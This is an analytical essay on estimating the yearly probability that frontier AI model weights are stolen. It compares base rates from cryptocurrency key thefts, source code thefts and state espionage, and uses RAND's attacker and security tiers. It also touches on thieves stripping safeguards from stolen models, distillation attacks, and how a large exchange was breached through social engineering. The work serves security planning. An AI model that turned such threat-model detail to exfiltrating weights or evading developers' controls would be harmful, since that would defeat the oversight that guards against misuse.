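# Choosing and combining reference classes for the probability of AI model weight theft

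## What is being estimated, and why past thefts of other things are used

AI model weight theft occurs when an unauthorised party obtains a usable copy of the weights of an AI model that its developer keeps closed. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Security planners, policymakers and developers have reason to want a probability for such a theft. Because it has almost no track record, they have to estimate that probability from thefts of other valuable things, which resemble weights in some ways and differ in others.

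### What a thief gets

Weights are worth stealing because nearly all the expense lies in producing them. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cites training-cost estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of that period. Reproducing such weights without stealing them takes computing power, training data and know-how. A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), and the architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights.

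A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, warns that malicious actors could remove the safeguards from a stolen model and would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that push companies to be cautious.

How much a stolen copy is worth depends on the model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access to the model, because the original developer has more hardware and lower costs. Banerjee also expects the weights alone to reveal little about how the developer trained them, and thinks a thief would gain less if freely downloadable models are only a couple of months behind. An unreleased model that speeds up AI research would be worth more to a thief, who could use it immediately.

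Access to a running model gives a user much less than this. Customers of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers, but the weights stay on those servers. A user who talks the model into misbehaving gets some temporary unsafe behaviour, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes, but no unconstrained copy. The developer can monitor the traffic and fix the weakness for everyone.

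Distillation is closer to theft. A rival sends a model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The result imitates some of the original's abilities, but it has different weights, and the rival still had to pay for training, so distillation is not weight theft in the strict sense. US security agencies say that six China-based firms have done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). If distillation counted as weight theft, the event would already have happened several times and there would be little left to estimate. RAND uses a wider scope of "theft, copying, or mimicry" and lists distillation as one of 38 attack methods, so its statements about the overall threat cover somewhat more than strict weight theft.

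Stealing research ideas is also a separate event from stealing weights. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, rates the defence of weights and the defence of "algorithmic secrets" on separate scales, mainly because their sizes differ. Dean compares a kilobyte of key insights with two terabytes of weights. An employee can probably memorise the kilobyte and leave with it.

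### Five things the question has to fix

Even with the event defined, "the probability of weight theft" has no value until someone settles five further points:

- Which developers? The question might concern one named company, or at least one out of all the frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the current limit of capability).
- Which model? A company's most capable system, perhaps unreleased, usually deserves better protection than an old model that it keeps around for a few customers.
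- Which attacker? A hobbyist and a foreign intelligence service have very different chances.
- What period? A chance that looks small over a year can look large over a decade.
- Must the theft become public? If a news report is what settles the question, then the answer measures theft, detection and disclosure all at once.

A newspaper might treat two different questions as the same. One is whether anyone will obtain any closed model from any of ten frontier developers from 2027 through 2029, even if the public never finds out. The other is whether one particular developer will publicly confirm, during 2027, that someone stole its most capable model that year.

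Two forecasters who agree on every fact can give very different probabilities if they answer different wordings of the question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each developer has a 3% chance per year of losing some closed model, that half of such thefts include the developer's most capable model, and that the victim publicly confirms one theft in five within the year. The first wording covers ten developers for three years, which gives 30 yearly chances of theft. If these are independent, the probability of at least one theft is 1 − 0.97^30, or about 60%. The second wording covers one developer for one year and counts only publicly confirmed thefts of its most capable model, so the probability is 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.3%, which is 200 times lower.

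Estimates from different records can be compared only in a common unit. The most practical one is the chance per developer per year of at least one successful theft, counting any closed weights, any attacker, and both secret and public thefts. Past thefts from other kinds of company can be expressed in the same way, since one can count companies and years for them as well. The unit is also easy to convert to cover more developers or years. If p is the chance per developer per year, then the chance of at least one theft across n developer-years is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

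That formula assumes that developer-years are independent, which is probably wrong. A flaw in software that all the developers use could expose several of them in the same month. Thefts would then cluster, so for a given p, the chance of at least one theft would be lower than the formula gives, and the chance of several together would be higher. Counting in developer-years also averages over companies whose defences differ a lot, and gives an outdated model the same weight as a new one.

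Much of the security literature uses another unit, the chance per attempt, and the two are easy to confuse. RAND's experts scored how likely a single operation was to succeed with a given method of attack, and RAND cautions that repeated attempts raise the overall chance. Dean's standard for a given level of weight security is a 95% chance of withstanding one attempt by an attacker of the matching strength to steal the weights in under two months. A developer that only just meets this standard and faces six such attempts in a year, one after another, has a 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%, chance of losing its weights.

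### Reference classes and base rates

Bicycle theft can illustrate the statistical terms. Suppose a commuter plans to start leaving a new bicycle at a railway station and wants to know the chance that someone will steal it within a year. The bicycle has no history to estimate from, so the commuter asks around and learns that over the past three years, regular users kept about 200 bicycles there and thieves took 30.

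The bicycles at the station are the reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one that the frequency of theft among them can inform its probability. Exposure is the amount of observed opportunity for theft, here 200 bicycles for three years, or 600 bicycle-years. Dividing the 30 thefts by the exposure gives the base rate, 5% per bicycle-year. The commuter can use that 5% as a prior, the probability before considering anything particular to the case, and then adjust it down for a heavy lock or up for an expensive frame.

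If owners reported only half of the thefts, the true number was 60 and the base rate was 10%. The correction for unreported thefts can be very large when information is stolen, because the owner still has the original and may never notice the copy. The disclosure probability is the chance that a theft is both detected and made public. Leaving it out of an estimate amounts to assuming that it is 100%.

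For companies the natural measure of exposure is the firm-year, one firm watched for one year.

### Attackers and defences on RAND's scale

"Any attacker" covers a huge range, which most writing on weight security divides using RAND's two scales. Operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) ranks attacking operations by their resources. Security level (SL1 to SL5) ranks defences by the attackers they can stop, so a developer needs SL3 to stop an OC3 attacker. The figures below follow Dean's restatement of the scale.

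| Attacker tier | Typical attacker | Budget for the operation | Duration | Team | Defence meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks | up to $1,000 | days | no figure | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers acting opportunistically | up to $10,000 | weeks | no figure | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | up to $1 million | months | about 10 | SL3 |
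| OC4 | Standard operations by state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | up to $10 million | about a year | about 100 | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | up to $1 billion | several years | about 1,000 | SL5 |

RAND describes the tiers as thresholds along a continuum, and each tier includes the abilities of all those below it. RAND points out that a state that has already built its tools and infrastructure pays far less for one more operation than the full cost of developing them, so the budgets probably make the defence look stronger than it is against the most capable attackers. How often attackers mount operations matters as well as how capable they are. Dean estimates that there are over 100 OC4 operations a year worldwide, against all targets, while RAND says that even the most advanced states mount OC5 operations infrequently.

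Insiders and states are hard to separate in practice. OC3 includes disgruntled employees, but a government can bribe or threaten an employee, or get its own candidate hired. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its 2026 stock market filing that people using false identities had applied for its jobs and that it expected more of them.

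If a developer's defences stop at SL3, most of its annual risk presumably comes from OC4 and OC5 attackers. That seems to be roughly the current situation. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta) relays assessments that place both companies at or below level 3, though *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputes them. A record made up mostly of petty crime is therefore a poor guide to that risk on its own, even if it is counted accurately.

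### A record with no confirmed cases

The obvious reference class is AI developers themselves, but Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented instance of model weight theft as of December 2025. Outsiders have got into AI companies since then, including the researchers in CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Still, no confirmed theft of closed weights seems to have surfaced a year later, and on 5 December 2026 Mehta was still describing it as something hackers could do. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently. Both statements can be true, because weights that a developer has already shared with outsiders can leak without being stolen from the developer.

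Zero thefts divided by any amount of exposure gives a base rate of zero, which few readers of the table above would accept as the probability for next year. The exposure is too small to support that estimate. Six developers over four years make 24 firm-years (a round figure for illustration). If the true chance of theft were 5% per firm-year and every theft came to light, there would still be a 29% chance of seeing no thefts, since 0.95^24 is about 0.29. If only one theft in five came to light, the visible rate would be 1% and the chance of seeing none would be 79%. A clean record over so few firm-years is evidence against very high rates, such as 30% a year with full disclosure, but it barely helps distinguish 1% from 5%.

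Attacks by the attackers who matter most are probably rarely disclosed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. A state that had stolen a model would also have a motive to keep quiet. Banerjee expects that releasing the model openly would harm the state diplomatically, and notes that a developer could recognise its own model, for example by training it to respond to a secret phrase and then trying the phrase on the suspect copy.

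The estimate therefore has to draw on other past cases. There are four main candidates, and none matches weight theft on every point. Cryptocurrency keys, like weights, are digital secrets that give a thief something valuable as soon as he has a copy, and their thefts can be counted unusually well because the losses usually appear on a public ledger. Source code thefts happen to technology companies whose offices, staff and networks are much like those of an AI developer. Thefts of weapon designs give some idea of what well-funded states can do when they badly want a contractor's files. Leaks and break-ins at AI developers involve the right targets, but there are few cases, and most known intruders got less than the weights of a leading closed model.

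## Why the choice of reference class changes the answer

A frontier AI developer is a technology company, a holder of valuable digital secrets and a target for foreign intelligence services. Organizations of each kind have suffered thefts, and there is no reason to expect the same base rate for all three. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes, the event is more common in some than in others, and the facts of the case don't determine which class is the right one.

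Roth and Tolbert (2025) retell a standard example in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only ten of them paid. Ten of the crowd are former boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian former boy scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if the reference class is the whole crowd, 10% if it is the former boy scouts, and 33% if it is the Canadians. Figures for Canadian former boy scouts would be more relevant, but Alfred is the only one in the crowd.

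### The narrowest class

The English logician John Venn discussed the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the best-known advice on it in 1949, recommending "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, accepts this but adds that a class should not be narrowed by features that make no difference to the outcome. Someone estimating the chance that a new bicycle will be stolen should therefore look at bicycles with similar locks, if there are enough of them, and ignore what food their owners like.

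This works well when data are plentiful. For weight theft, the narrowest class is frontier AI developers, and their short record without a known theft excludes only very high rates. Even if every theft came to light, the 24 firm-years used earlier could not quite rule out a true rate of 12% a year. These statistics are hardly reliable, so Reichenbach's advice is to use a wider class.

There is more than one way to widen the class. Dropping "AI" gives technology companies, for which there are records of stolen source code. Keeping only "holder of a very valuable digital secret" brings in cryptocurrency firms. Neither class contains the other, so neither is narrower. Reichenbach thought such conflicts had no formal solution and that the only remedy was more data on the overlap, which here would mean waiting for thefts from AI developers. Some philosophers object to the narrowest-class principle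 more generally. Williamson (2022), for example, argues in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction* that it faces formidable problems.

A narrow class may also give a vaguer answer than a broad one. In Wallmann's example, someone might know the exact share of smokers in a broad group, but only that between 20% and 50% of 32-year-old Austrian men smoke. One policy is to use the precise figure whenever it falls inside the vague range. The philosophers Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng defended an approach of this kind, but Wallmann argues that it can produce unreasonable probabilities. It would also be little help with weight theft, because almost any figure from another industry would fall within a range from zero to 12% or more.

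Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects people who treat probability as a degree of belief as well as those who define it as a frequency. In Hájek's view, every account of probability that gives real guidance about what to expect has its own version of the problem. Hájek proposes treating probability as always relative to a condition, so "the probability of theft" is incomplete until someone adds a condition such as "given that the victim is a technology company". This removes the puzzle about which number is the true one, but Hájek concedes that it leaves open which condition a forecaster should act on.

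### Choosing a class as one chooses a model

The reference class problem often arises in law. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) describes a plaintiff who blames a chemical spill for her cancer and needs to show that the spill doubled her risk. She will compare herself with women under fifty with no family history of cancer, to make her background risk look small. The defendant will point out that she smokes, to make it look larger. If the jury insists on using every fact about her, the reference class will contain only her, and there will be no statistics from which to estimate her risk.

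Cheng proposes treating the choice of reference class as a choice between statistical models. A very narrow class fits the past closely but predicts badly because it also fits random noise, like a curve drawn through every data point. A very broad class misses real patterns, like a straight line fitted to curved data. The best-known formula for balancing these errors, Akaike's, gives a model the score 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of quantities fitted to the data and L is the probability of the data under the fitted model. Lower scores are better, so an additional quantity improves the score only if it raises ln L by more than 1.

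When the narrow class is nearly empty, the formula can favour merging it with either of two industries whose rates differ widely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one industry had 10 thefts in 1,000 firm-years and another had 30, while AI developers had none in 24 firm-years. Giving AI developers their own rate raises ln L by about 0.24 compared with merging them with the first industry, and by about 0.72 compared with merging them with the second. Both gains are below 1, so the formula favours merging. The forecaster learns that AI developers have too little history to be treated as a separate class, but gets an estimate of roughly 1% or roughly 3% depending on which industry was considered.

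The 24 firm-years without a theft also can't show which industry is the better match. They fit the lower rate slightly better, but a record with no thefts would favour the lower rate whichever industries were compared.

Cheng acknowledges that nobody knows how to find the single best model of anything, but a court only has to decide which of two parties has offered the better reference class. A forecaster working alone has no opposing party to propose a rival class, and the formula can't supply one the forecaster didn't think of.

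Franklin prefers to start from features. A feature is relevant if knowing it helps predict the outcome, and the ideal class consists of the cases that share all the relevant features. If that class is too small or empty, wider classes that share some of the features are still informative. If their rates are similar, the choice between them hardly matters. If their rates conflict, Franklin says, how to combine them is an unsolved problem, and people argue about which feature matters more. Ordinarily, we could check relevance by looking for correlations in the data, but there are no known weight thefts, so the argument has to rest on background knowledge about how thieves and defenders behave. Franklin thinks such knowledge needs scrutiny, for instance by a committee of experts, because people have persistent biases, such as overweighting very rare disasters.

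More data would help in a way that better philosophy probably can't. Roth and Tolbert show that someone who makes thousands of predictions, such as a hospital estimating which patients will return, can largely avoid the reference class problem. If two models disagree about many patients, the outcomes for those patients will show that at least one model is wrong. This test requires many outcomes in cases where the models disagree, and the handful of frontier developers won't produce that many soon.

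### The outside view

Psychologists came to reference classes by studying why plans go wrong. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished singular evidence about the case at hand, such as a new novel's plot and author, from distributional evidence about how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels usually sell. They found that people rely on singular evidence even when it is scanty, and neglect distributional evidence. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, describe decision makers' strong tendency to treat each problem as unique.

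The two approaches are usually called the inside view and the outside view. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) repeats a story of Kahneman's that shows the difference. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel estimated it would need 18 to 30 months. When asked how long comparable teams had taken, a curriculum expert on the team recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

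Flyvbjerg turned the idea into reference class forecasting, a procedure for large building projects. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in it. Rail projects had cost on average 44.7% more than forecast and roads 20.4% more, and the forecasts had not improved in 70 years. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

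Planners underestimate the combined chance of many unlikely failures, and an outside view protects against this mistake. Kahneman and Tversky point out that a building is finished on time only if nothing goes wrong, and that many unlikely mishaps can add up to a likely delay. A developer that reviews its defences one route at a time is prone to the same mistake. If each of RAND's 38 attack methods had a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999^38, or about 3.7%. A base rate from past thefts removes the need to combine these chances, because it includes thefts by every route, even ones nobody had thought of.

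An outside view can still take account of the details of a case. Kahneman and Tversky proposed setting the final estimate between the class average and the expert's impression, and closer to the average the less well such impressions have predicted past outcomes. So a well-informed insider's opinion that a developer has excellent security should lower the estimated probability of theft, but only to the extent that similar opinions have been accurate. They presented their procedure as a suggestion that nobody had yet evaluated systematically.

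I think even advocates of this would have to say that it doesn't fully apply to weight theft, because they set limits on it themselves.

Kahneman and Tversky called some problems "essentially unique", such as predicting when leukaemia would be cured, and said that experts facing them had only singular evidence, meaning evidence about the particular case. Flyvbjerg concedes that reference class forecasting may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent, and that a good class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Kahneman and Tversky offer a partial remedy, which is to change the quantity being compared. For example, two very different products can be compared by the percentage each went over budget, even though their development costs may not be comparable. Counting thefts per firm-year similarly makes it possible to compare weights, keys and blueprints, whose dollar values would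 be hard to compare.

### Reference class tennis

*“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that people who use the outside view in disputes about new technology pick whichever reference class gives the answer they already favour, then treat further argument as a failure of discipline. Yudkowsky calls the resulting exchange "reference class tennis". In the dispute behind the essay, one person classed a predicted leap in machine intelligence with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson classed it with the arrival of farming and industry, and Yudkowsky could as easily have classed it with the origin of life. Each class led to a different forecast, and the outside view offered no way to choose among them.

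Yudkowsky accepts the experiments and agrees that students who expect to finish an essay ten days early, but have always finished one day early, should predict one day. These students have many past essays to go by, and the new one differs from them no more than they differ from each other. He sees no reason to extend the result to cases that differ more from the past ones, where he would rather reason about causes and settle for vague predictions.

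Hanson replied that the two views lie on a continuum, and that calling a kind of argument weak does not end the conversation. In his view, people should argue about the categories themselves by asking what detail each one leaves out and how well forecasts based on it have done. Participants in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments had many possible reference classes for every political question, and the best of them still forecast well. However, their questions usually had closer precedents than weight theft does.

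In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the AI 2027 scenario, lists things that people call the outside view, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds weird. Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class at all, and worries that the good results of actual reference class forecasting give people unearned confidence in the other methods. Kokotajlo would drop the phrase and name the method instead, using "analogy", for example, for comparisons with fewer cases or looser similarities than a reference class should have. A reviewer answered that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful concept, and another reader still found the labels apt for distinguishing between reasoning from patterns and reasoning about mechanisms. *Model Combination and Adjustment* makes the milder suggestion of saying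 "an outside view" and never "the outside view".

By Yudkowsky's standard, reference classes from outside the AI industry are analogies. Thefts of cryptocurrency keys, for example, resemble each other much more than they resemble the theft of a frontier model. Thirty thefts in 1,000 firm-years put the cryptocurrency industry's rate at roughly 2% to 4% a year. That rate has some value for estimating the risk to AI developers, but whether it applies to them is much more uncertain, and counting more key thefts will not reduce that uncertainty.

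### Missing denominators and famous thefts

Even a well-chosen reference class can give a bad rate if the count is wrong. The most common mistake is to count known thefts and leave out the firms that had no thefts.

Suppose an analyst searches ten years of news and finds 20 thefts of source code from 16 companies (the numbers are invented). That is 20 thefts in 160 firm-years, or 12.5% per firm-year. But the search could only find companies with a reported theft. If another 184 companies held comparable code and had no reported theft, the rate of reported thefts was 20 in 2,000 firm-years, or 1%. For ten AI developers over three years, assuming independence, the chance of at least one theft is 98% at the analyst's rate and 26% at the corrected rate.

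Secret thefts, by contrast, make the estimated rate too low. If only one theft in five became public, the 200 companies suffered 100 thefts and the true rate was 5%. The two errors partly offset each other here, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel in general. The denominator can also be too large. An analyst who counted 2,000 software companies, most of which had no code worth stealing, would get a reported rate of 0.1%.

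Forecasters can also introduce bias earlier, when they choose which industries to look at. Tversky and Kahneman explained in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. An industry with several spectacular thefts comes to mind first and so becomes the reference class, and those same thefts are likely to make its rate high.

Choosing an industry because its thefts made the news can bias the estimate upward, even if the forecaster counts every firm in it correctly. If 20 industries each have a true annual theft rate of 1% and are each observed for 100 firm-years, there is about an 81% probability that at least one will have three or more thefts by chance. A forecaster who picks that industry will get a rate at least three times too high. It is safer to list industries by their resemblance to AI developers, including any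 not known for thefts, before looking up how many thefts each has had. Cryptocurrency is an obvious candidate for this bias, since its thefts are a large part of why people think of it.

Publicity also affects which cases we know about within an industry. Franklin discusses a court that had to estimate how much heroin the smuggler Charles Shonubi had carried on seven earlier trips without being caught. The court used the average amount found on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. Smugglers who get caught may well carry different amounts from those who don't. Likewise, known thefts of data probably include too many by careless thieves and too few by intelligence services.

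### Six criteria for judging a record

No formula picks the right reference class for weight theft, but a forecaster can decide what counts as a good match before looking at any rates, which makes it harder to choose a class for the answer it gives. The six criteria below cover the features most likely to change the chance of theft and the two things needed to measure that chance.

| Criterion | What to find out about the record | How a mismatch distorts the rate |
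|---|---|---|
| Attacker skill | Which of RAND's tiers, OC1 to OC5, most of the thieves belonged to | Less capable thieves than those who target AI developers make the rate too low |
| Attacker motive | What the thieves gained, and how quickly they could use or sell it | Loot that a thief can spend at once attracts more attempts, which makes the rate too high |
| Defender's security | Which security level, SL1 to SL5, the victims had roughly reached | Victims with weaker defences than AI developers make the rate too high |
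| Size and portability of the asset | How much data the thieves had to move, and whether one person could carry or memorise it | Small secrets are easier to remove unnoticed than terabytes of weights, which makes the rate too high |
| Visibility of successes | What share of successful thefts becomes public, and how soon | Hidden thefts make the rate too low |
| Countable denominator | Whether anyone can list the firms at risk, including those that lost nothing | Counting only victims makes the rate too high, and counting firms with nothing to steal makes it too low |

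Theft rates depend more on the gap between the attacker's skill and the defender's security than on either alone. A well-defended contractor facing a foreign intelligence service could have the same theft rate as a careless start-up facing ordinary criminals. Motive also matters, since a capable attacker who doesn't want the asset poses little risk. Thieves may want AI models more as the models become more useful to them, so even a reference class that matches AI developers well today could understate their theft rate a few years from now.

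## Evidence from thefts of cryptocurrency keys

Cryptocurrency is digital money that its owners control with private keys. A private key is a secret number, 32 bytes long for the main currencies, and anyone who knows it can sign a transfer of the coins it controls. The network carries out any correctly signed transfer and can't undo it, so a thief's copy of a key works as well as the owner's. The main reason for comparing keys with weights is that a stolen copy of either is as usable as the original. Many of the most valuable keys belong to custodians, companies that look after other people's coins. The largest are exchanges, where customers buy and sell coins.

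Thefts of cryptocurrency keys are also a useful reference class because outsiders can see the coins leave on the public ledger, or blockchain. The disclosure probability for a large theft from an exchange is therefore probably close to 100%. However, the ledger records only movements of coins, so it doesn't show when a thief has copied a key and is waiting to use it.

### Bybit and Binance

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, from Bybit, then the second-largest exchange by trading volume. Bybit held these coins in a cold wallet, which stays offline for safety. According to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, at least three employees had to approve any transfer, using a web page run by an outside supplier, Safe.

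According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the attackers tricked a developer at Safe, Bybit's supplier, and took over his workstation. They then altered the page that Bybit's employees used, so that employees who believed they were approving a routine internal transfer instead signed over control of the wallet. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (Yavas and Brömme, 2026) points out that the signatures were valid and the blockchain's cryptography was never broken. Bybit (2025) said that two outside forensic firms had found no sign of a break-in to its own systems, and the Safe Ecosystem Foundation confirmed that the attack had come through a developer's machine. Both organizations blamed the Lazarus Group, a hacking group that works for North Korea.

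Bybit's loss remained the largest cryptocurrency theft on record for 20 months, until thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest exchange, on 29 October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but by then the attackers had learned who worked on its wallets. In September a fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to open a coding test that contained malware. From that engineer's computer, the attackers reached two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs Binance's transfers.

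The FBI attributed the theft from Binance to North Korea (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). North Korea denies responsibility. Donnelly (2026) notes in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* that Binance's own systems signed every transaction, so nobody stole its keys. Donnelly adds that another exchange, Bitget, had lost $387 million the same way in September.

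### Counts and totals

Firms that trace stolen cryptocurrency disagree about how many thefts there are. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) reports $2.87 billion stolen in nearly 150 hacks in 2025, just over half of it from Bybit. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025) reports that Chainalysis, a competitor of TRM Labs, put the year's total above $3.4 billion and North Korea's share at roughly 59%. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* also gives $3.4 billion, but across 656 incidents, 79 of them North Korean. The incident counts differ by a factor of more than four and the dollar amounts by about a fifth, since small thefts raise the count much more than the dollar total.

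TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) reports 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, more than in any earlier six months, but only $972 million stolen, about 66% of it by North Korea. The median loss was $219,000. In 125 of the hacks, the thief exploited a flaw in a smart contract, a blockchain program that holds and moves money automatically. About 15% of the hacks were attacks on the systems and credentials that control coins, and these accounted for 76% of the losses.

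The Bitget and Binance thefts then sharply raised the year's totals. By 30 October, TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* put North Korea's thefts for 2026 at $7.4 billion, or 85% of everything stolen, which implies a total of about $8.7 billion. A day earlier, Chainalysis had put the share near 89%. The Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒, which relays this figure in *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026), notes that nobody had said whether it included the Binance theft. It almost certainly does, because the same data set puts North Korea's thefts since 2021 at $13.24 billion, nearly twice the $6.75 billion that Chainalysis had counted for all years up to the end of 2025. The country's other known thefts in 2026 are far too small to explain the difference.

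Dollar totals are a poor basis for estimating a probability when a single theft can multiply them. TRM Labs attributes 100 thefts since 2017 to North Korea, and five of them (Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin) account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion total.

### A rate per large exchange

*Economic Analyses of Security Investments on Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2019) gives an older rate for the market as a whole. It uses Moore and Christin's count of 27 exchanges breached in 1,918 days to derive a 1.4% chance that at least one exchange is breached on a given day, or about five breached exchanges a year. Converting this to a rate per firm requires knowing how many exchanges were open. If there were 50 on average, the rate was about 10% per firm-year.

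A more current rate can be calculated from thefts since the start of 2025. Three large exchanges, Bybit, Bitget and Binance, have each lost more than $300 million to thieves in that time. The 20 exchanges with the most trading volume account for about 39 firm-years from 1 January 2025 to 5 December 2026, so the rate is 3/39, or about 8% per firm-year.

The cut-off at 20 exchanges is arbitrary, and using only the ten largest would double the rate to about 16%. Lowering the size threshold for thefts could also add cases, and a single extra one would raise the rate from 8% to about 10%. With only three thefts, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.6% to 22% even if they were independent. They probably weren't, since investigators blame the same country for all three.

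The choice of period probably also inflates the rate, because the period draws attention for containing the two largest thefts ever. A longer period gives a much lower rate. Of the five big North Korean thefts since 2017, only the same three hit exchanges that would be in the top 20. Ronin was a bridge, a service for moving coins between blockchains, and DMM Bitcoin was a smaller Japanese exchange. Three thefts from 20 exchanges in nearly ten years is about 1.5% per firm-year. This leaves out thefts by anyone other than North Korea, so the true long-run rate is somewhat higher.

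Including smaller exchanges or decentralised finance (automated lending and trading protocols) changes the rate again. TRM Labs says only that there are "thousands" of protocols, tokens and smart contracts. The last two rows of the table assume 5,000 possible targets.

| Class | Thefts | Firm-years | Rate per firm-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 largest exchanges, losses over $300 million, 2025–26 | 3 | 39 | 8% |
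| 50 largest exchanges, same thefts | 3 | 96 | 3% |
| 20 largest exchanges, North Korean thefts over $300 million, 2017–26 | 3 | 197 | 1.5% |
| All targets including protocols, any loss, first half of 2026 | 207 | 2,500 | 8% |
| All targets including protocols, break-ins to systems and credentials only | 31 | 2,500 | 1.2% |

The two 8% figures agree by coincidence. One covers a state's thefts from the richest firms in the industry, and the other mostly covers small thefts through faulty code, which have no obvious counterpart at an AI company. If there were 2,000 targets instead of 5,000, the rates in the last two rows would be 21% and 3%. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of targets, so the wider class is much less useful than its 207 cases suggest.

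### How well the class matches

On the six criteria, the record of large cryptocurrency exchanges does well on attackers and visibility but badly on what there is to steal.

| Criterion | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker skill | Good | A state group spent five months on Binance, which fits OC4 |
| Attacker motive | Poor | Thieves want money, and coins are money already |
| Defender's security | Unclear | Exchanges vary, and nobody has rated them on RAND's scale |
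| Size and portability | Poor | A key is 32 bytes long |
| Visibility of successes | Very good | Large transfers appear on a public ledger |
| Countable denominator | Fair | Anyone can list the large exchanges, but not the protocols |

Dean puts a model's weights at two terabytes, about 60 billion times the size of a key. A thief can copy a key in an instant, whereas moving terabytes out of a company takes time and may set off an alarm, so the rate of key theft is too high as an estimate for weights. But a key's small size also helps the defender. A custodian can lock it inside a device that signs transfers and never reveals the key, as TRM Labs recommends. A developer has to load the weights onto the servers that run the model, which gives an intruder more places to look for them and makes the rate for keys too low. The first effect is probably larger, provided developers limit and monitor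 what leaves their networks.

**Tricked signatures.** None of the three big exchange thefts seems to have involved copying a key. In the Ronin theft of March 2022, the attackers did get keys, according to Yavas and Brömme, and took about $615 million. The closest AI parallel to the Binance theft is an intruder making a developer's servers run a model for him, which isn't weight theft. On a strict reading, then, the count of copied keys behind the 8% is zero, as it is for weights.

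That reading is probably too strict. The intruders at Binance controlled wallet developers' computers and held working credentials, and someone with equivalent access at an AI company might well be able to copy the weights. It is hard to tell from incident reports how often they could, and TRM Labs' category of break-ins combines stolen keys with misused signing systems. So the rate for exchanges is too high here, by an unknown factor.

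A thief can start spending or swapping stolen coins within minutes, but needs a lot of hardware to get much use from a frontier model. Exchanges should therefore attract more attempts than AI developers do, which is another reason their theft rate is too high an estimate for model weights. Greig reports in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (2026) that Binance had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts that year. The one that succeeded, less than 2% of the 58, cost the company $6.3 billion.

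On the other hand, nobody can freeze a copied file, whereas issuers can freeze some coins, and Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of what the thieves took. North Korea is also unusual in robbing exchanges on this scale to fund itself, but several richer states could want a frontier model and already have the hardware to run it.

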